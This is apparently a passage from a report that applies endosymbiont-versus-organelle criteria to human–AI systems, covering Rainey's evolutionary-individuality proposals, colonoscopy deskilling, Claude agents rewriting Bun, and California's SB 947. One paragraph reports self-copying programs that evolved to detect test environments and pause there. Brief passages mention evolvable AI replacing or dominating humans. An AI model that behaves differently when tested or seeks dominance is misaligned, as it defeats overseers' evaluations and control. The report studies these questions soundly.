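Laboratory cultures may make inheritance look more reliable than it is. *The endosymbiont of Epithemia clementina is specialized for nitrogen fixation* describes how researchers obtained their strain from a Californian stream by diluting samples for eight weeks in a medium without organic carbon or usable nitrogen compounds. There, a daughter cell that received no nitrogen-fixing body would probably starve, so all the surviving cells would have one even if some divisions left a daughter without any. Counting the bodies in both daughters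 of many individual divisions, in a medium with added nitrogen, would show whether the diatom distributes them more evenly than chance would.

### Division as the line

Hammond and colleagues list nuclear control of division among the changes that produced mitochondria and plastids, along with gene loss, protein import and shared metabolism. None of these papers proposes host-driven division as the border between endosymbionts and organelles, but there is a reasonable case for it.

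Reproducing is arguably the most important thing an organism does for itself. A bacterium that imports hundreds of proteins but still divides by its own means has kept an ability that the bacterium in *Angomonas* has lost. Host-driven division can also limit conflict between the partners. In a cell with several endosymbionts, one that divides faster than the others will leave more copies, even if it slows the host. If division depends on host proteins and the host limits their supply, a fast-growing variant gains much less. Using host control of division as the criterion also includes mitochondria and chloroplasts, whereas requiring strict synchrony would exclude human mitochondria.

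One objection is that this criterion might be too easy to meet, since the host needed a duplicated gene for ETP9 and a way to get the protein to the right place, but no import machinery. But as under Nowack's criterion, one gene can be enough if the endosymbiont cannot multiply without its protein.

A stronger, practical objection is that nobody can yet test the criterion in *Paulinella* or in the nitroplast's alga. Division is synchronized in both partnerships, but synchrony does not show whose proteins carry it out. A criterion based on division therefore cannot yet classify the two cases that the import criterion classifies most clearly.

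The table shows how each definition would classify the two cases.

| Definition | Bacterium in *Angomonas deanei* | Nitrogen-fixing body in *Epithemia* |
|---|---|---|
| Any protein import (Theissen and Martin) | organelle, if ETP3 and ETP8 are inside it as images suggest | undecided, since the six proteins may not enter |
| A transferred gene whose protein returns (the 1985 criterion as Gruber reports it) | endosymbiont; the one known transferred gene makes a protein that works elsewhere | endosymbiont; no working transferred gene known |
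| Dependence on imported proteins (Nowack) | undecided; the essential protein acts from outside | not shown |
| Three scales of integration (Keeling and Archibald) | high on cellular integration, low to middling on genetic | fairly high on cellular integration, low on genetic |
| Shared descent (Gruber) | doubtful | organelle, if the partners need each other and never spread separately |
| Loss of the whole genome (Oborník) | bacterium | bacterium |
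| Host-driven division | organelle | not shown |

Gruber's criterion gives a doubtful result for *Angomonas* for two reasons. Researchers removed the bacterium from one strain with an antibiotic, and the host survived on a richer medium, so not every host needs its bacterium. van Geelen-Kuenzel and colleagues cite work from 2021 on repeated "endosymbiont capture" in *Angomonas*, in which a transferred bacterium replaces the one already there. If this happens without mating, the host and bacterium do not share one line of descent, even though their division is tightly coupled.

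Maurya and colleagues call the bacterium in *Angomonas* an intermediate between endosymbiont and organelle, and Maurya writes in his thesis that it already meets some of the criteria for an early-stage organelle.

ETP9 is a good reason to amend Nowack's criterion. It performs a function that the endosymbiont has lost and that no nutrient could perform, yet it apparently crosses no membrane. The criterion would be more consistent if it counted any host protein that acts directly on the endosymbiont and that the endosymbiont needs in order to multiply. With that change, the bacterium in *Angomonas* would be an organelle. The status of the nitrogen-fixing bodies in *Epithemia* would remain undecided until someone identified what divides them.

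Few other bodies would meet the amended criterion for now, because researchers have looked for such proteins in so few hosts. Researchers could also test the criterion by building a symbiosis. In a 2025 press release on idw, Nowack suggested that the mechanism might one day let researchers develop a synthetic symbiosis in which the nucleus controls the endosymbionts. If a bacterium without its own division genes could persist for many generations in a host that supplied the missing proteins, host-driven division would be enough to bind the two without a general import route.

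## Whether people and AI could form one evolutionary individual

Mitochondria and the cells that house them began as separate organisms and now reproduce together. Evolutionary biologists call this a transition in individuality, in which things that once reproduced on their own become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. In the same way, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. Paul Rainey, who studies the origins of multicellular life at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, has asked whether people and AI systems could become such a unit, and what role people would have in it.

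### The test for an evolutionary individual

A population evolves by natural selection when its members differ, when the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and when offspring resemble their parents. An often-quoted version requires offspring to inherit their parents' reproductive success. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers that too strict, because a trait can evolve as long as offspring inherit the trait itself.

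Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, applies the conditions to the whole. A honeybee colony meets them because colonies differ, leave daughter colonies, and pass on their traits through a single queen. Human societies also differ, and one can displace another, but they don't meet the conditions because the winning society leaves no offspring societies that resemble it. Rainey compares this displacement to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. Gruber's criterion similarly requires two partners, the host and the endosymbiont, to share one line of descent.

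Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, puts reproduction at the centre of Darwin's theory. When a larger unit takes over reproduction, its parts lose their capacity to evolve independently, a process he calls "de-Darwinization". Animal bodies do this to their cells in two ways. A body grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells start out nearly identical and there is little variation for selection to act on. Most of them, such as skin and liver cells, also leave no descendants in the next generation, so any advantage one of them gains ends with the body. Cancer shows that body cells keep some capacity to evolve independently, because a tumour is a line of cells that multiplies while harming the body.

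Mitochondria have lost much of this capacity too, because a useful mutation in one of their many nuclear genes spreads only if people who carry it have more children.

McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, expected that once a larger unit can feed, reproduce and defend itself, its parts will lose much of their internal complexity. He compared the number of kinds of parts inside cells and found significantly fewer in the cells of animals and land plants than in protists, the single-celled eukaryotes that live independently. McShea suggests that selection for economy removes structures a cell no longer uses.

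His result comes from comparing living species, so it does not follow the loss as it happened. A loss of abilities alone also cannot show that something has become a component, because parasites and cave fish lose parts they no longer use without becoming parts of a larger individual.

### How a pair could start to evolve as one

Natural selection cannot explain how a transition in individuality begins, because it can act on a whole only once that whole varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. Rainey proposes that outside conditions can supply these properties first, which he calls scaffolding. Suppose bacteria grow in mats around separate reeds in a pond. When one mat collapses, a cell from another can drift over and found a new mat on the empty reed. The mats now vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, though the bacteria have not evolved any means of forming them.

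Rainey's colleagues tried a version of this in the laboratory:

1. They mixed two strains of a bacterium that differ only in whether they glow red or green, and put the mixture into 60 separate wells. An even mixture looks yellow.
2. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mixture, discarded the rest, and moved two samples of about 100 cells from each surviving well into fresh wells.
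3. In a control, they chose the 30 surviving wells at random.

After 35 rounds, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every control well, while the wells chosen for colour still contained both strains. Because the researchers copied the two strains together, selection had acted on the pairs even though nothing bound the strains to each other.

The experiment does not show a bond evolving between the strains, so Rainey relies on a mathematical model for that step. In the model, selection favours interactions that keep the mixture steady, and these interactions persist after the outside rules are removed. The step matters a great deal for people and AI, because no one expects the outside rules to last forever.

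For people, a law could take the researchers' place. Rainey imagines one that requires everyone to have an AI device and requires parents to have its contents copied to a device for each child. People and their devices would then reproduce together, and each child and its device would resemble the parents and theirs. Nobody would have to build AI into human eggs or sperm.

### Three routes to a shared lineage

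Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds two other routes. He calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage generates the new component from within itself, as humans generated AI. Biology has partial precedents. A duplicated gene arises inside an organism and stays part of it. The cells of a transmissible cancer, such as a tumour that spreads between dogs, came from one animal's body and now form a separate lineage. In experiments with bacteria, mutant cells that exploited a simple group could become the group's means of reproduction, which is closer to Rainey's idea.

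The table applies the test to the human–AI pair on each route.

| Route | Does the pair reproduce? | Do offspring pairs resemble their parents? | Meets the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI that does not reproduce | No, only the people do | Only in their human traits | No |
| AI lineages that reproduce | Yes, if people and AI become reliably coupled | Yes, if the coupling passes on | Possibly |
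| AI handed from parents to children | Yes, whenever a child receives a copy | Yes, if the copy keeps what the parents' AI learned | Yes, under a stable rule of transmission |

Rainey says today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, broadly fit the persistent route. Developers retrain and update them, so later versions keep earlier improvements, but the models do not reproduce independently. They can still affect human evolution by changing who does well, as a pond's reeds affect its bacteria. In a boundary case, institutions might let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Rainey thinks this would move towards a transition but remain largely outside one, because the combination itself would have no offspring.

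In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, start by imagining a single AI spread across the world, which does not replicate but advises people, mediates between them and learns from them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible future of this kind, in which people supply the reproduction and energy and AI is the informational hub. By the test in Rainey's later paper, such a system would not be an evolutionary individual. Selection also could not act on a single worldwide system, because it would have no others of its kind to compete with.

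On the second route, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI* that such systems may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment.

Breeding might not keep AI lineages aligned with people's interests. In a *Max Planck Research* magazine essay, Rainey (2023) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated any that grew faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that detected the test environment and paused their growth there. When Ofria varied that environment at random, others evolved that hedged their bets.

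Replicating AI would also not automatically form an individual with people. Partners with separate lines of descent can have conflicting interests, and Rainey expects that they would need ways to punish or avoid bad partners, as partners in biological symbioses do. If an AI lineage could spread without people, it might gain little from staying coupled to them, and if it replaced them, there would be no joint individual. In a statement from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned of a transition in which evolvable AI would "replace or at least dominate humans".

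Rainey considers AI handed from parents to children the clearest candidate. He notes that parents already pass on phones with their applications, and that a child's new device may come with the parents' subscriptions. A child's AI would belong to that child alone, who would pass it on in turn, so selection could act on the two together. A beaver's dam can also outlast the beaver and affect later generations, but it is part of those generations' surroundings. Rainey also thinks it would work best if the AI came from one parent, by analogy with mitochondria, which would probably conflict inside the child if they came from both.

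### Businesses that copy themselves

Another example in the 2026 paper is businesses, which vary and compete but, as Rainey acknowledges, do not ordinarily reproduce. A business could reproduce if it encoded its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in portable AI software. Someone could copy the software to a new site, where it would recruit new people and run a business much like the first.

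In an invented case, two delivery companies each have ten depots, and each company uses different software to run them. Each depot of the first company produces one new depot every two years, and each depot of the second produces one every four years. After eight years, the first company has 160 depots and the second has 40, so the first company's software runs 80% of the depots, up from half. If that software spread faster because it had a stricter rule for dismissing drivers who ignore its routes, the rule now applies in 80% of the depots without any manager having had to decide that it was good for the industry.

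This is one round of selection between two types. For selection to continue, the copies must also differ from one another and pass on their differences. That could happen if each depot's software learned from its own drivers and customers, and new depots started with what their parent depot's software had learned.

Rainey expects such organisations to select, train or retain people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines and decisions. In the invented case, this could happen without anyone intending it, because software cannot reproduce a depot's way of working if the drivers keep changing it. Software that hires and keeps compliant drivers therefore copies that way of working more faithfully. The prediction is about who stays in the job, and it doesn't require any change in human genes, since drivers' children inherit nothing from the depot.

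In this case, the evolutionary individual would be the business together with its software. Each copy would recruit its own people, as many corals take up algae from the sea. People would be less like mitochondria than if parents passed AI on to their children. The business could depend on having drivers even if no driver's family line depended on the business.

Rainey compares people to mitochondria when he considers what would follow if selection came to act on people and AI together. One of the two microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which the nucleus now controls. Rainey argues that the partner that starts a transition does not necessarily end up in control, so people could become an essential but subordinate part even though they made the AI. Hochberg is calmer about this, saying in the institute's 2025 account that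 many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable forms of organisation.

### Whether copied companies are offspring

Copying software to a new site does not by itself make the new site an offspring. When a restaurant chain opens a branch using its shared manual, we would normally say that the chain has grown. Godfrey-Smith points out that biologists have similar trouble telling reproduction from growth. An aspen sends up new stems from its roots, and it is hard to say whether each stem is an offspring or more of the same tree.

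For the depots, the answer depends on who controls the software. If head office sends every depot the same update each month, their differences disappear before any depot can pass them on. If head office also decides where to open the next depot, selection acts mainly on the company. The depots would count as offspring only if they kept their own versions of the software and the successful ones gave rise to more depots. Rainey's condition that the software be portable makes this possible, but a company has good reasons to prevent it, since depots that become different are harder to manage.

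Dependence between people does not settle whether they form one evolutionary individual either. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* discusses Yohay Carmel's proposal to assess human societies by their size, their specialisation and whether their members can persist outside them. Societies have grown, and people have come to depend on one another far more. But a society can become internally dependent without becoming something that reproduces, and no human society has a specialised reproductive caste like a honeybee queen. Likewise, a company whose staff could no longer work without its AI would not necessarily be something that reproduces.

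### People who can reproduce without AI

AI devices depend on people from the start, but people can have children without AI. Rainey acknowledges this difference from the eukaryotic cell, but argues that continued selection on the pair would soon make people dependent too. He supports this with the bacterial experiment and the model in which bonds between partners evolve.

But 35 rounds of selection took the bacteria only ten weeks. At 25 years per generation, 35 human generations would take 875 years, and the law that makes parents pass on their AI would have to stay in force for much of that time. Rainey expects people and AI to adapt faster because AI can learn and respond in real time. A person could come to rely on AI out of habit within a few years, but their children could grow up without it, whereas no mitochondrion can regain the genes it has lost. The scenario therefore depends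 almost entirely on the law, and if a government repealed it after a few generations, people would probably still be able to reproduce without AI.

### Software that people redesign

Mutations arise regardless of whether they help an organism, but engineers change software on purpose. HUN-REN notes that evolvable AI could inherit traits it acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Rainey compares updating persistent AI to the inheritance of acquired traits, and concedes that with replicating AI the boundary between evolution and design would stay blurred.

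A deliberately designed system can still evolve by natural selection, which requires variation and inheritance but no particular source of variation. Farmers have deliberately shaped crops for thousands of years, and crops still evolve. The more serious problem is that a redesign can erase what the system inherited. If a developer replaces its model every year, a child's AI may resemble the AIs of other children born that year more than it resembles the parents' AI. The pair of person and AI would then lack heredity and would not meet the conditions for natural selection.

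In his essay, Rainey answers that devices and operating systems can change at any speed, as long as children inherit what the algorithms have learned about responding to people. This works if the inherited part strongly affects how the AI behaves and the new software can still use it. One could check this by comparing children's AI systems with their parents' and with those of unrelated children of the same age.

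Others doubt that AI evolves in the relevant sense. The blog post *Is evolvable AI a threat?* lists Maarten Boudry's reply to Müller and his colleagues, which describes evolvable AI in its title as "domesticated, not feral". On that view, people are its breeders. A breeder can drive a great deal of evolution in a species, but, as Gruber observed of crops and livestock, the two species can remain separate.

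### Why AI and not hammers

Some critics object that Rainey's argument would also apply to hammers, which people have long made, improved and handed down. Rainey largely accepts the parallel, since a hammer can affect its owner's survival and hammer designs evolve as users pass them on. But he replies that a hammer hardly responds to its user, whereas AI can learn from a person, act on what it has learned and change what the person does next. He thinks this lets mutual dependence develop much faster.

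The reply explains why AI might bind itself to people more quickly, but the test concerns reproduction and inheritance, neither of which requires learning. A family that always passed its hammers from parent to child would also meet the formal conditions if the hammers differed in ways that affected how many children the family had. Rainey can accept this, since he says such combinations of people and objects deserve consideration, but then hammers and AI differ only in degree.

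Even if a person and an AI met Rainey's test for an evolutionary individual, that would not make them a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would make them a cognitive individual.

### How far Rainey commits himself

Rainey's claims have become more cautious. In 2023 he wrote that transitions involving people and AI were "imminently realizable" and might emerge without anyone intending them. In a 2026 paper he calls the analysis of human–AI relations "speculative", and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the paper does not predict a transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing his 2023 paper, had already described the proposal's line of enquiry as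 more speculative than the others in the issue.

*Cognition spaces* (2026) also raises the possibility that human–AI pairs could become a new unit of selection over long timescales, and outlines a mathematical framework for studying it. No one has yet measured whether any existing human–AI pair or AI-run business leaves offspring that resemble it, which is the evidence the test requires.

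## Applying the criteria to people in AI-run systems

Most of the criteria biologists use for organelles are easier to check than Rainey's reproduction test. They concern what a part needs, where the instructions for making it are, and what controls its numbers. We can ask similar questions about a job.

### Four questions about a job

The translation in the table is original to this report. It treats the person as the endosymbiont and the AI-run system as the host.

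| Biological criterion | Question about a job | Answer that suggests a component |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on imported proteins (Nowack) | Can people still do the work without the system? | No, and nothing else can fill the gap |
| Gene transfer (the 1985 criterion as Gruber reports it) | Has their know-how moved into the system? | Yes, and they no longer have it themselves |
| Host-driven division | Who decides on hiring, dismissal and headcount? | The system |
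| Shared descent (Gruber) | Can people leave, or belong to several systems? | No |

The table leaves out two definitions. Theissen and Martin treat any protein import as enough to make an endosymbiont an organelle. By that definition, everyone who follows directions from a phone would be a component of the phone's software. Oborník draws the border at the loss of the whole genome, which would apply only to someone with no abilities left.

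An endosymbiont that needs its host dies without it, but someone who loses a job usually survives, so the criteria apply to a person's role at work rather than to their life. Wages are like small molecules, because another employer can supply them. A judgement that someone can no longer make without a particular system is more like an imported protein.

### Working without the system

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine, because a clinic can switch a tool off and count what its doctors find without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyse the images and mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

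Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some dates and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

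In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Even if the software caused the whole fall, the doctors kept about four fifths of their detection rate. This is far from dependence in Nowack's sense, since a bacterium that has lost its DNA polymerase cannot copy its DNA at all. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, though they are so rare that the study could have missed a real difference.

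The software may not have caused the whole fall. All four centres adopted it, so there was no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later patients were slightly younger. Doctors with a heavier workload may have looked less carefully, whether or not they had used the software.

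The examinations with the software give some support to this explanation. Their detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors achieved before the software arrived. But Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised the rate by 8.1 points. If it helps that much, something else probably lowered detection in all the later examinations.

By contrast, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already lost skill by the time they worked without the software. Both explanations fit the Polish figures, and the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

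Chance may also explain why rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. An unusually high rate tends to be partly due to chance, and it usually drops when measured again. The researchers themselves raise this possibility.

There is also evidence against lasting harm. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study a "reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with this kind of software.

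Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without the software in random order. The most useful trial for testing dependence would keep the software off for months and measure whether the detection rate recovered. If it did, the doctors would only have been out of practice.

### Where the know-how is

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how his own knowledge went into the process. The agents were copies of Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

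1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how the patterns in Bun's Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents.
2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data must stay in memory, which Rust needs to know and Zig leaves to the programmer. They recorded the answers in a second file, and Sumner read over both.
3. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.
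4. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, showed whether the new program behaved like the old one.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions and let them redo the work. For instance, some agents justified poor workarounds with long comments, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours.

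This is a fairly close match for gene transfer, because the system can now use knowledge that had been in an engineer's head. But Sumner still has that knowledge, so it is like a transferred gene whose original copy still works.

Sumner reports no loss of skill, though he did not measure it. He says that anyone who understood the old code can understand the new code, because the agents translated it so literally. But an automated tester now sends the faults it finds in some parts of Bun to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. If engineers only approve fixes, they may become worse at writing them.

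The software used in Poland is a better match for the nitroplast, which imports many proteins without any known gene transfer. The software was a commercial Olympus product, so it could take over part of the 19 doctors' work without first learning anything from them. A system can therefore replace people's know-how without acquiring it from them.

### Who decides who stays

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), a law on dismissal by software. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

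The law bars employers from disciplining or dismissing an employee solely on the output of an automated system. An employer may rely mainly on one, but a person must then corroborate the result, for instance with personnel records or witness interviews. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on software, and the employee can ask for a description of the data the software used.

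National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that checks timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer finds in the employee's file that they are on protected leave, the employer cannot use the software's output to dismiss them.

SB 947 covers only part of the control question. It lets employers leave decisions about hiring, promotion and the assignment of work entirely to software. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have applied to those decisions. SB 947 also does not cap headcount. A companion law, SB 951, requires employers to say in their layoff notices when automation is a main cause of a mass layoff, but it does not stop the layoff.

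SB 947 also leaves out many of the people whom software manages most directly. An earlier legislative analysis, *SB 947*, defined a worker to include independent contractors. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's June 2026 analysis, *SB 947* (2026), still listed decisions about "deactivation", or closing a worker's account on an app. The final text covers only employees and drops deactivation, so a courier who works in California as a contractor gains nothing from it.

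The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through apps, including the self-employed. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a person's account. Platforms must also explain these decisions and review them on request. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Requiring a human decision does not guarantee that a human controls the outcome. If a manager signs every dismissal that the software recommends, we cannot tell from the signatures whether the manager or the software is deciding. The manager may be approving everything without looking, or may agree because the software is right. A similar doubt arose over which partner times the bacterium's division in *Angomonas deanei*.

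A regulator could test whether reviewers control the decisions by slipping known mistakes into the software's recommendations, such as an employee on protected leave marked as absent without reason. Reviewers who catch most of the mistakes are exercising control, but if they let nearly all of them through, the software is in effect deciding who keeps their job.

A platform can also reduce its number of couriers without closing any accounts, by lowering pay until some leave, much as a host might limit its endosymbionts by restricting their food supply. Rules about dismissal do not affect this kind of control.

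### Leaving, or belonging to several systems

A courier can often work for two delivery apps on the same evening and switch to whichever pays better. In this respect couriers are like the algae in reef corals.

Some workers have less freedom, such as migrants whose visas are tied to one employer and who may have to leave the country if the job ends. Medieval serfdom came closer still to shared descent, since serfs generally could not leave the manor without their lord's permission and their children inherited the same status. Both arrangements depend on law and do not require software.

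Leaving may become harder if a person's record stays with the system. A courier with years of good ratings on one app usually starts with none on another, so switching is a setback even where no rule prevents it. The setback would be much smaller if couriers could take their ratings with them, so it results from how the platforms are set up.

### Scoring a courier, an engineer and a factory worker

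I score each question from 0 to 1, where 1 is the answer that suggests the person is a component. For know-how, ½ means that the system has a usable copy but the person still has theirs. The courier is a typical self-employed one, whose app offers orders, sets the pay, tracks each delivery and can close the account. The engineer is Sumner, and the system is his group of agents. The third case is a control, an assembly-line worker with human managers and no AI.

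| Question | Courier | Engineer supervising agents | Factory worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on the system to do the work | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Know-how moved into the system | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| System controls hiring, dismissal and headcount | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unable to leave or belong to several systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

All three can do part of their work alone. The courier can still ride and deliver but needs another source of orders. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in a year without AI, so he can program without agents. But he estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and says that his team would never have done it. The factory worker can still fit a part but cannot make the whole product. Adam Smith described the same thing in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a pin workshop where ten men made some 48,000 pins a day, though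 none could have made twenty a day alone.

Workers' know-how also moves into organisations that don't use AI. In 1911 the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor wrote that managers should collect workers' knowledge and turn it into rules. A factory that follows his advice has a copy of what its workers know, just as a delivery app has a record of slow routes and restaurants.

The engineer differs from the other two only on control. Sumner decided how many agents to run (about 64 at the peak), forbade them certain commands, and merged the finished code himself. The agents, if anything, resemble the endosymbiont, since they did only what his instructions and permissions allowed and stopped when he no longer needed them.

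But his score depends on what we count as the system. If the system is Anthropic, his employer, the company's managers presumably decide whether he keeps his job, and he scores 2, like the factory worker.

The courier and the factory worker score the same on every question, so no weighting of the questions can separate them. The translated criteria therefore detect membership of an organisation, whether or not it uses AI. We could separate the two by asking whether software decides on dismissal, but the biological criterion does not depend on what the host is made of. Adding that condition would only make the use of AI part of the test.

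A larger difference is that Taylor's rules were useless until a worker followed them, whereas agents applied Sumner's guide to more than a thousand files without needing a person to carry it out. Once a system can use people's know-how without their help, it can manage without them, and the work can continue even if their skills fade.

Even this is older than AI. In the early nineteenth century, the Jacquard loom wove patterns from punched cards, doing work that had needed a skilled weaver's helper. AI extends this to a far wider range of tasks, and its know-how can be copied exactly to a new site. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* bases its argument about self-copying businesses on that possibility. But the four questions do not measure the range of tasks or the accuracy of the copies, so they would miss whatever is new about AI-run systems.

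### Where the translation fails

People can relearn skills, whereas an endosymbiont rarely recovers a lost gene. A doctor who has come to rely on software can relearn a skill by practising without it, with help from colleagues, books and recordings. AI can also make some commitments easier to undo. Sumner writes that until very recently, the choice of programming language was a "one-way decision" for a project like Bun, but his AI agents reversed it in 11 days.

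Relearning a skill is harder if a whole profession has lost it, because nobody is left to teach it. The Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, so they had learned to find adenomas long before the software existed. Trainees who always use the software might never learn to find them unaided. The study included no trainees, and Budzyń and colleagues say that less experienced doctors need to be studied separately. A skill that no living person has would be more like a lost gene, though people could still rediscover it.

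People can also refuse, organise and change the rules that govern them, which no mitochondrion can do. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both SB 947 and SB 951, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). After the 2025 veto, supporters proposed a narrower bill, which became law. A union can also agree to give up SB 947's protection through an explicit waiver in its collective agreement.

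The ability to change the rules is unevenly spread. The employees who gained protection under SB 947 had a union federation to sponsor the bill, while contractors were included in earlier drafts but later dropped. Whether people can change the rules may therefore matter more than any of the four questions. Two workers who both score 2 are in very different positions if only one of them can bargain over the software.

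A score does not show whether anyone is wronged. Surgeons depend on hospitals for nearly everything they do, follow hospital procedures and can be dismissed, but few people would say that this alone wrongs them. In the timecard example, an employer who dismissed the person on protected leave would wrong them, even if they could easily find another job. And if the software in Poland did weaken the doctors' skills, the people most at risk were the patients whose adenomas the doctors missed, and those patients were not part of the system's workforce.
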